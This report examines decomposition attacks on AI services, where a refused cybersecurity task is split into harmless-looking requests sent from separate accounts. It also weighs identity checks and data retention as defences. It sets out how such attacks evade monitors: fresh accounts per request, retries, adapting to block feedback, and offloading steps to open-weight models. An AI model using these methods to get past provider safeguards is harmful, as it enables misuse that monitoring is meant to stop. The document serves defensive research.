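Let *R* be the largest number of attempts anyone makes at one piece. Let *d* be the share of honest requests that the defender must block to stop every one-attempt attack. When all honest users look new, *d* is the sum, over all tasks, of the share of honest users who want that task's least requested piece. Let β be the share of honest requests, including repeated attempts, that the defender actually blocks.

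If the defender stops a share *x* of attacks, it refuses a share *dx* of honest users *R* times each. For every honest user, there are then *Rdx* blocked requests out of 1 + (*R* − 1)*dx* in total, so

β = *Rdx* / (1 + (*R* − 1)*dx*).

Solving for *x* gives the lowest possible attack success rate:

max{0, 1 − β/(*d*[*R* − (*R* − 1)β])}.

When *R* = 1, the formula is the earlier result with both quantities expressed as shares. It assumes that honest users arrive at a steady rate, retry until they succeed or have made *R* attempts, and remain indistinguishable from the attacker throughout.

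The next table uses *d* = 0.0506, the value that corresponds to the median of the 800 random groupings, and assumes the defender may block 1% of honest requests.

| Attempts allowed | Attacks that succeed | Honest users refused every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.2% | 1.00% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 0.50% |
| 16 | 98.8% | 0.06% |

The last column shows that much of this deterioration comes from how the limit counts refusals. A person whom the defender refuses 16 times uses up 16 refusals, so a limit on blocked requests covers fewer and fewer people as attempts increase. If the limit applied instead to the share *f* of honest users who never get through, the success rate would be

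max{0, 1 − *f*/*d*},

which doesn't depend on the number of attempts. A defender could keep refusing 1% of honest users and hold the success rate at 80%. But it would have to recognise every rewording of the same request, which only the ideal defender can do reliably.

Being able to recognise honest users doesn't fully solve the problem either. In the most favourable case, where a single attempt never succeeds, a defence that can block at most 1% of requests still lets 37% of attacks succeed with two attempts and 92% with sixteen.

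### How the researchers tested real monitors

The tests began with 491 synthetic cybersecurity programming tasks, which the researchers ran only in a local sandbox. Two commercial models refused all of them. An open model with its refusals removed acted as the attacker. It divided each task into one request per required output and sent the requests separately to a stronger service. Automated tests checked whether each answer worked and whether the combined answers completed the task.

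Only 262 tasks met every condition, including that the attacker's model couldn't complete the task alone. The others were excluded because the requested code or the combined program didn't work, so decomposition often failed even without a defence. The success rates below apply only to tasks where decomposition worked.

Language models created the matched benign requests by rewriting each piece as a request from a harmless setting, varying the language, organisation and tone. The researchers kept a rewritten request only if its answer passed the same tests as the attacker's. The 91 tasks are those with at least ten matched requests for every piece.

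A policy could refuse at most 1% of matched benign requests and 0.5% of unrelated requests from real ChatGPT users. The researchers chose each policy's threshold on one set of tasks, then tested it on 21 similar tasks and on 23 tasks from 11 families new to all the defences. The table shows the results when the attacker had one attempt at each piece.

| Policy | Attacks that succeed, similar tasks | Matched requests refused | Attacks that succeed, new families | Matched requests refused |
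|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Word-pattern classifier | 94.6% | 1.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Granite Guardian, a safety classifier | 100% | 0% | 99.0% | 0.3% |
| TwinGate | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Clustering monitor | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Judge with a running summary | 97.6% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 64.7% |
| Judge with task descriptions | 94.4% | 1.4% | 48.6% | 19.0% |
| Judge with a capability record | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
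| Matching to known pieces | 93.9% | 1.4% | 83.5% | 4.6% |
| Exact record of all traffic | 0% | 22.3% | 0% | 25.5% |

Among the policies that stayed within both limits, the best stopped only 2.4% of attacks on similar tasks. On the new families, the thresholds of several policies no longer fitted, and the judge with a running summary stopped most attacks by refusing about two thirds of the honest requests. Choosing new thresholds on those families didn't help much. The best policy still let 96% of attacks succeed at a 1% limit on refused matched requests, and 60% at a 10% limit. No monitor with an adjustable threshold stopped every attack without refusing at least 65% of matched requests.

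The scores behind five of the eight monitors separated the original attack requests from ordinary traffic well, with a ROC-AUC between 0.97 and 0.99. But none of the eight could reliably tell those requests from matched benign ones once the researchers removed an opening passage that appeared only in the benign requests. The ROC-AUC was then between 0.49 and 0.54, close to guessing.

The main tests also rotated which request counted as the attacker's, so that a monitor couldn't gain from clues like that opening. Across 1,381 threshold settings on the new families, monitors typically blocked the attacker's requests only 1.03 times as often as the matched ones. Because the rotation makes attackers and honest users interchangeable by design, this ratio shows what happens if they look alike, but it isn't independent evidence that they do.

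Flaws in the test versions of five monitors make their poor results less informative. The clustering monitor and the three other policies with judges used the same small language model as the judge, and it read only the first 400 characters of each request. Nearly all the matched benign requests opened with more than 400 characters of harmless background, so in those cases the judge did not read the actual question. In the tests behind the table, TwinGate read only 64 tokens, less than 5% of a typical request.

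Repairing TwinGate's input made it better at recognising the pieces, but it still blocked nothing within the limits. Almost every request closely resembled an earlier one, so no usable threshold separated the pieces from other requests. Sun, Li and colleagues had reported recall above 76% for TwinGate, but they tested it mostly on short questions about general subjects, with few matched benign requests. Long programming requests with many near-duplicates are much harder for a system that compares vectors.

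### One record per account or one for all traffic

The exact record in the last row doesn't have these flaws, because the researchers specified which piece each request provided. It lists the pieces the service has already supplied and blocks any request that would complete a task. It is a perfect version of the capability record, so its results depend only on the accumulation unit.

If the service keeps a separate record for each account, an attacker who uses a new account for every request is never blocked. The attack success rate is 100%, and the service refuses no matched benign requests.

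A single record for all traffic stops every attack, but it also combines requests from unrelated people. Once users have, between them, received all but one piece of a task, the service has to refuse everyone who asks for the missing piece. On the similar tasks, this meant refusing 22.34% of matched benign requests.

This is more than the minimum, because the defender uses the record to decide on each request as it arrives, without knowing which piece the fewest honest users will want. A defender who knew all the requests in advance could have stopped every attack by refusing 17.12% of the same matched requests. Deciding in real time meant refusing about 1.3 times as many.

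For comparison, the researchers calculated what a defender could do if it knew who combined the answers. It could keep one record for each group of people who share answers, and so stop every attack without refusing anyone. Keeping a record for each account is a poor substitute because it treats an attacker with several accounts as several users. A single record for all traffic is also a poor substitute, since it treats unrelated users as one attacker.

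The global record refuses a much smaller share of honest requests when unrelated traffic is counted. In one simulated mix of traffic, only 0.061% of honest requests were for any of the protected pieces. At its refusal rate for the new families, the record would refuse 0.0155% of all honest requests in that mix, or about one in 6,500. Sun and colleagues prefer to count only matched requests, because adding unrelated traffic lowers the percentage without helping anyone who needs the capability. Both figures matter to a service, since 0.0155% measures the disruption to its total traffic and the matched rate, about a quarter, measures how often honest requests for these capabilities would fail.

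### Retries, feedback and padding in the experiments

Retries removed almost all the protection that the monitors provided. In a test of whether the benchmark could register a successful defence, the word-pattern classifier held the attack success rate to 8.75%, and the policy that matched requests to known pieces held it to zero. These are averages over the settings where each refused no more than 1% of matched requests. With a second attempt at each piece, the success rates rose to 98.75% and 98.88% respectively. With five attempts, both reached 100%.

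On the new families, the results also depended on how many honest users wanted the same pieces. With about 11.6 matched benign requests for every attack request, every policy within the limits let at least 99.4% of attacks succeed on the first attempt and all of them on the second. With only one matched request per attack request, attacks succeeded on the first attempt 40% of the time against the judge with a running summary and 65% of the time against the judge with a capability record. By the fifth attempt, those rates rose to 84% and 100%.

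In 3,072 simulated settings, Sun and colleagues separately measured how much attackers gain from seeing whether their requests are allowed or blocked. An attacker who always presented requests in the same way had a median success rate of 47.2%. An attacker who adapted to these answers reached 99.4%, almost the same as the 99.8% for one who knew in advance how likely each approach was to work. The defender gained no comparable information, because it can't tell whether a block stopped an attacker or an honest user.

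The most successful attackers in the retry tests used a new account for every request and no padding. On the new families, adding harmless requests changed the success rate in only 4 of 720 comparisons, and never by more than one percentage point. Padding has little effect there because a new account has no earlier suspicious requests to dilute. It becomes useful when the attacker has few accounts and has to send several pieces through the same one.

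The attacks didn't need many accounts either. In the tests with five attempts and many matched benign requests, an attack took an average of 3.45 requests without a defence and 5.42 against the policy that blocked the most, with each request sent from its own account. The assumption that new accounts cost nothing is therefore less extreme for decomposition attacks than for an attack that needs thousands of accounts.

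### How far the results apply

The theorems hold when their assumptions do, but the experiments don't show how often those assumptions are met. All the tasks involve computer programs, whose pieces have clear boundaries and pass or fail automated tests. In other fields, a partial answer may be worth something, and it may be harder to tell when a task is complete.

Liao and colleagues found that partial refusals, which the allow-or-block model leaves out, can still help an attacker. They split each of 600 harmful aims into five milder questions, put these to several models, and had another model combine the answers. GPT-5.2 refused only 1.8% of the questions outright and partially refused 19.2%, the highest share of any model tested. When judges compared how useful the combined answers were for the harmful aim, GPT-5.2's were still competitive with those of the other models. DeepSeek's chat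 model refused 11.1% outright, and its combined answers were comparatively less useful. A service that answers cautiously instead of refusing may therefore get less protection than the theorems assign to a block.

Stopping the final piece may also come too late when an AI agent carries out the steps itself. Pramod and colleagues point out that an agent typically does some harm, such as obtaining someone's credentials, several requests before the one that completes the task. The model by Sun and colleagues, however, counts an attack that never receives its last piece as a complete failure.

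Nobody has published data on how attackers share answers outside a service or how reliably a service can link their accounts. Sun and colleagues therefore present their groupings as test conditions, not as estimates of real traffic. The number of matched benign requests, which language models wrote for the experiment, is also a test condition. A service could use its own logs to estimate how often established customers ask for sensitive capabilities, though it would still have to judge which of those customers were honest. That estimate would help show whether the service's own figure is likely to be nearer 0.80% or 17.54%.

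The assumption that attackers and honest users are interchangeable deserves the most scrutiny. The clustering monitor by Brown and colleagues relies on the opposite assumption, that the pieces of an attack end up close together because they share subtle features that come from its objective. In their tests, one supervising model wrote all the subtasks in each exercise, and these often concerned the same files or application. The monitor could use such traces even when the requests came from different accounts. An attacker who sends only requests that an unrelated honest user might have written would leave far fewer traces.

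The two results are compatible because few of the harmless requests in Brown and colleagues' traffic asked for the capabilities that the attacks needed. When few honest users want a capability, a monitor can block suspicious requests for it without refusing many of those users, even if it can't tell who sent the requests. The monitor's advantage in those tests may therefore come partly from recognising rare capabilities, not just from connecting accounts. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to repeat the tests with professional penetration testers sending the same kinds of request from their own accounts.

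## What do longer records and identity checks cost?

A service that can't link an attacker's accounts can still make new accounts harder to get, and it can keep records long enough for a slow attack to show up. These measures mostly burden honest people, who hand over documents, wait for approval or let the provider store work they would rather keep private.

### Why limits per identity fail when identities are cheap

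*The Sybil Attack* (John Douceur, 2002) examines computer networks in which one participant can pose as many. If no trusted authority certifies identities, a network can require each newcomer to solve a puzzle that takes all the computing power of an ordinary machine. An attacker with ten times that power can still pass as ten participants. The puzzle limits the attacker to ten identities only if everyone solves it at the same time, because otherwise the attacker can reuse the same machines to create more. Douceur concluded that without a central authority such attacks are always possible, except under unrealistic assumptions.

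An AI company is the central authority for its own service, but attackers can still reuse what its identity checks ask for. To check for uniqueness, the company therefore also has to keep a record of what it has already accepted. Without that record, the same phone number can receive verification codes for more than one account.

### The price of *N* identities

Under a plain sum with threshold *h*, an attacker needs more than *H*/*h* accounts to complete a task with a total score of *H*. If each identity has a price of *c*, the attacker pays more than *cH*/*h*. Doubling the price raises this minimum as much as halving the threshold does. But halving the threshold causes more false alarms among all users for as long as they stay, whereas a sign-up check that doubles the price burdens each newcomer once.

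In the earlier seven-step task, each step scores 0.5 and the threshold is 1.5. An account can complete two steps without reaching the threshold, so the attacker needs four accounts. The prices and rejection rates in the table below are invented. For comparison, the table includes a network of 24,000 accounts, the number Anthropic reported in its distillation case.

| Check at sign-up | Price per identity | Cost of 4 accounts | Cost of 24,000 accounts | Honest newcomers turned away, per 100,000 |
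|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | $0.10 | $0.40 | $2,400 | 0 |
| Phone number | $1 | $4 | $24,000 | 1,000 |
| Payment card | $10 | $40 | $240,000 | 3,000 |
| Government ID and selfie | $200 | $800 | $4.8 million | 8,000 |

The ID check is a serious obstacle to the large network but a modest expense for someone with a seven-step task. Blocking requests doesn't change this much. Even against the policy that blocked the most requests, Sun and colleagues measured an average of 5.42 accounts, which would cost only about $1,080.

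The price *c* is also no higher than that of the cheapest way around the check. An attacker may pay someone else to pass it or steal an account that has already passed. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports misuse involving business customers' stolen credentials. Such an account has a history of honest use, so it also avoids rules that are strict only for new accounts.

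A service can turn away fewer people by checking only those who want a risky capability. If 2% of newcomers want it, the ID check in the table rejects 160 people per 100,000 newcomers instead of 8,000. But this protects the service only if the pieces of an attack fall within the restricted capability, and pieces that look ordinary may not.

### What each check adds

Phone checks mostly just raise the attacker's costs, and only slightly, because people can rent numbers. They also exclude anyone without a number of their own. Payment checks cost the attacker more and provide evidence for linking accounts, since accounts that share a card probably belong together. However, payment checks exclude people without a bank account and tie a legal name to the user's conversations. Anthropic's *Why am I being asked to verify my payment method?* is a help page for users asked to complete such a check.

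OpenAI's rules for verifying organisations have become stricter. When the company introduced the check, an ID could verify one organisation every 90 days (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI wants your ID before you access its future APIs*), so one person could verify about four a year. Under OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, each person can now verify only one account or organisation, so four verified accounts require four people's documents. Further attempts may lead to a block. A business may also have to show registration or tax records, which are harder for an informal group or a one-person project to provide.

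OpenAI rejects expired IDs, digital IDs, mobile driving licences and documents from countries outside its supported list. Staff can't override or explain a result. Someone who fails keeps their existing access and is denied only what the check protects. One developer's complaint, *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, describes a worse outcome, in which the customer submits a government ID and passes the document check but gets neither access nor a second attempt.

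Anthropic began asking some consumer users of Claude for a government ID and a live selfie in April 2026, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*. An outside company, Persona, runs the check and extracts a template of the user's face, which counts as biometric data. If it leaks, users can't change their face the way they could change a password. Anthropic says the data stays between the user, Persona and Anthropic unless a valid legal demand requires otherwise, and that users get several attempts at verification.

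Rate limits on new accounts work best against attackers who need to send many requests. If each new account could send ten requests a day, 24,000 accounts would need 67 days to send the 16 million requests in the distillation case, but the limit would not affect a seven-step task.

A waiting period before new accounts get full access is a smaller burden on an attacker who opens a hundred accounts on the same day and lets them all age together. The burden grows once the service starts banning those accounts, because the attacker needs replacements that have already waited. If the service bans ten a day and the wait is 30 days, the attacker has to keep 300 more accounts waiting, and pay for each one if the wait requires a paid plan. Honest new users also have to wait the full 30 days, even if their need is urgent.

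### Restricted access to cyber capabilities

OpenAI combines several of these checks for its most dangerous capabilities. Its Daybreak programme relaxes refusals for approved security work in two tiers, Blue and Red. Individual applicants for Blue must be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan, verify their identity and sign in with a physical security key. Red, which covers penetration testing and exploit development, is open only to organisations.

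The security key probably doesn't raise the price of a second identity by much, because OpenAI checks signed information about the key's model, which doesn't identify the owner. The key mainly makes an approved account harder to steal. Similarly, OpenAI by default accepts programmatic requests for GPT-6 Cyber, the most specialised model, only from internet addresses the customer has registered. Someone with a stolen access code would also need to get into the customer's network.

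OpenAI forbids customers from reselling Daybreak access or building it into products for outsiders. This also helps monitoring, because a reseller's account would put many unrelated people's requests in one linkable group.

Identity checks can shut out legitimate security researchers. Daybreak isn't available in every region, and OpenAI says its support staff can't override a failed verification. OpenAI also had to remove access from some Blue users because of a fault in its own verification process, and asked them to apply again without promising approval. Anthropic was stricter with its Mythos model in early 2026, limiting it to about 50 organisations, according to Dataconomy (2026). Such a small limit makes it nearly impossible for an attacker to buy a fresh identity, but it also excludes almost every honest defender.

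OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes stricter safeguards for some users of a model that the company rates as critically capable in cybersecurity. OpenAI refuses a broader range of requests from accounts it considers higher risk, and its monitors read more context for high-risk users. This limits the extra scrutiny to fewer people, but the benefit depends on what makes an account high risk, which OpenAI doesn't specify. If the rating relies on past behaviour, a new account starts with a clean rating.

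OpenAI expected the safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately wants, including for work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. It also planned to give Blue users advanced access, after first giving it to a small group of testers. So far, only Red organisations get fewer refusals on Astra.

### Proving uniqueness without giving a name

*Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to limit accounts without collecting names. An issuer, such as a government, gives someone a cryptographic credential after checking that they are a real person and don't already have one from that issuer. When the person opens an account, their device proves that it holds a valid credential without revealing which one. It also produces a pseudonym that stays the same for that service but differs for every other. The service can use the pseudonym to refuse a second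 account or keep out a banned user, but neither the service nor the issuer can trace it to a person, even if they cooperate.

If a service accepts credentials from only one issuer, an attacker who needs four accounts needs four people. If it accepts several issuers, one person might get a credential from each and open that many accounts. Accepting only one issuer keeps the limit strict but gives that issuer power over who can take part. Adler and colleagues acknowledge this danger, along with unequal access and the theft or transfer of credentials.

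Identity transfer is the hardest problem for misuse monitoring, because the price of an identity falls to whatever someone will accept for lending theirs. Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024) make this criticism of proof-of-personhood systems in *Compressed to 0*. They studied Idena, a blockchain network that paid each verified person, and found organisers controlling the accounts of many real people. These accounts all passed the uniqueness test even though they didn't act independently.

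The privacy protection also weakens security. Because the pseudonyms differ between services, two AI companies can't tell when the same person has sent each of them half of a task.

### What providers allow a monitor to remember

Verified identities help a monitor only if it still has evidence to link to them. The table is based on four sets of terms: OpenAI's data controls for developers, Anthropic's *Covered Models*, its plan for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, and its retention rules for flagged business chats.

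| Arrangement | What a monitor can use later | Who can review the text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's developer service, by default | Prompts, replies and classifier outputs for up to 30 days, or longer if law or safety requires | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, Zero Data Retention | No prompts or replies, except images flagged as possible child abuse | Nobody, with the same exception |
| OpenAI, Zero Data Retention with Private Safety Processing | Related requests, kept in storage that the customer controls | The customer |
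| OpenAI, Private Retention | Encrypted text on OpenAI's systems | Automated systems only, unless the law requires more |
| OpenAI, Safety Retention | Only text that a classifier flags | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's most capable models, by default | Prompts and replies for at least 30 days | Automated systems, and approved staff in limited cases |
| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | A rolling window of traffic, in the customer's storage if it chooses | The customer |
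| Anthropic, flagged chats | Text for up to two years and scores for up to seven | Anthropic |

Zero Data Retention is a contract option available only to approved business customers. OpenAI makes these customers responsible for making sure their users follow its policies. The provider therefore gives up its record in return for knowing more about the customer. That exchange fails if an outsider steals the customer's credentials.

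Rules that keep only flagged text work poorly against decomposition attacks. Safety Retention doesn't keep the text of a piece that looks acceptable, so a monitor can't reconsider it when later pieces arrive. Anthropic's two-year rule has the same gap after the first 30 days. Under Anthropic's seven-year rule, a score can outlast the text by five years, and nobody can check whether the score was right once the text is deleted.

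OpenAI's terms may allow a cumulative score per account without any stored text. Zero Data Retention excludes "customer content" from the abuse logs, and the terms describe classifier outputs as metadata derived from that content. But OpenAI says in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that its existing safety systems for Zero Data Retention customers judge each interaction individually.

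A 30-day record forces an attacker to work slowly. Suppose a service adds up scores from the past 30 days, again with steps scoring 0.5 and a threshold of 1.5. An attacker who sends one step every 16 days never has more than two on record, so the total stays below the threshold, and seven steps take 96 days. Without a record, the same work could take an afternoon. With a 90-day record it would take more than nine months, but the service would hold three times as much of everyone's text.

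### The case for retention and the case against it

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the security argument for retention. Classifiers may be able to detect repeated jailbreak attempts and campaigns of espionage or extortion only by examining many requests together, which is impossible if a service deletes each request after checking it. Such a service also has no record of how an account's owner behaves, so it can't notice when someone who has stolen the account behaves differently.

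By default, Anthropic's staff can't read retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can do so in cases such as a safety flag, and Anthropic records each access in a log that the reviewers can't alter.

The privacy objection to longer records is that nearly all the stored text belongs to people who have done nothing wrong. It may include legal advice, medical records or unpublished business plans that the customer promised a third party not to share. A court can also override a provider's promise to delete text. In May 2025, a US judge in the *New York Times* copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have deleted. Not storing text in the first place protects it from later court orders, theft and policy changes.

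OpenAI and Anthropic are both trying to monitor stored text without having their own staff read it. Under OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, automated systems look for patterns in text that stays in the customer's storage, and OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert. Anthropic's version sends flags to the customer, whose own staff review them. Anthropic doesn't charge for this, but customers who choose to hold the data pay their cloud provider for storage and transfers. Until the system is ready, some eligible customers can use Anthropic's Fable models with no data retention, so for now the least data is kept from customers with the strictest privacy duties.

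These designs suit a bank watching for a stolen account or a rogue employee. They are weaker if the customer itself is the attacker, because the customer investigates its own alerts. OpenAI can still act on the signal it receives, and Anthropic's real-time classifiers and enforcement continue to apply. Neither company explains how its system would combine evidence held by different customers. If two customers each send half of an attack and neither half triggers an alert, the provider may have no evidence to combine.

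### What data protection law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets a company keep personal data only as long as its purpose requires, so the company needs a reason for the period it chooses, whether 30 days or 300. Under Recital 49, network security counts as a legitimate interest for processing data if the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate. But the recital is mainly about protecting computer systems from attack, so a provider that stores chats to stop its users from harming other people probably has to justify that purpose separately.

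Article 22 of the GDPR also limits profiling by generally giving people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Where the regulation allows such a decision because of a contract or the person's consent, the person can ask for human review and contest the result. One refused answer would rarely have a significant enough effect, but losing an account needed for work might. In that case, a rule that no one can override a failed check would be hard to defend. In the SCHUFA case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. A harm score that almost entirely determines a ban could raise the same issue.

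Face templates used to identify someone get stronger protection, and companies usually need explicit consent to process them. That consent must be freely given, which is doubtful if users would otherwise lose access to the service.

### Work that leaves the provider's sight

If an attacker splits a task among three companies, each receives only part of it, even if all three keep perfect records and verify every customer's identity. Even a provider's best score for linking accounts doesn't help, because the other requests are on other companies' systems. The same can happen with a single model sold through several channels. Anthropic's retention policy covers its most capable models on every cloud platform, but the records from Amazon's and Google's platforms stay in those companies' infrastructure.

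Providers could exchange warnings, and OpenAI already receives information from security partners to prevent fraud and abuse. A warning about a known attacker is fairly easy to share, but detecting a decomposition attack would require companies to compare harmless-looking requests and sender identifiers. That would expose far more honest users than any one company's record does, and it would conflict with the promises behind Zero Data Retention.

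Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and no provider has a record of that use. If an attacker can complete four of the seven steps with a local model, only three require a monitored service, and two accounts are enough for those. At $200 per account, the ID check then adds $400 to the cost of the attack instead of $800. As open models improve, attackers have to buy fewer identities, while honest newcomers face the same check as before.
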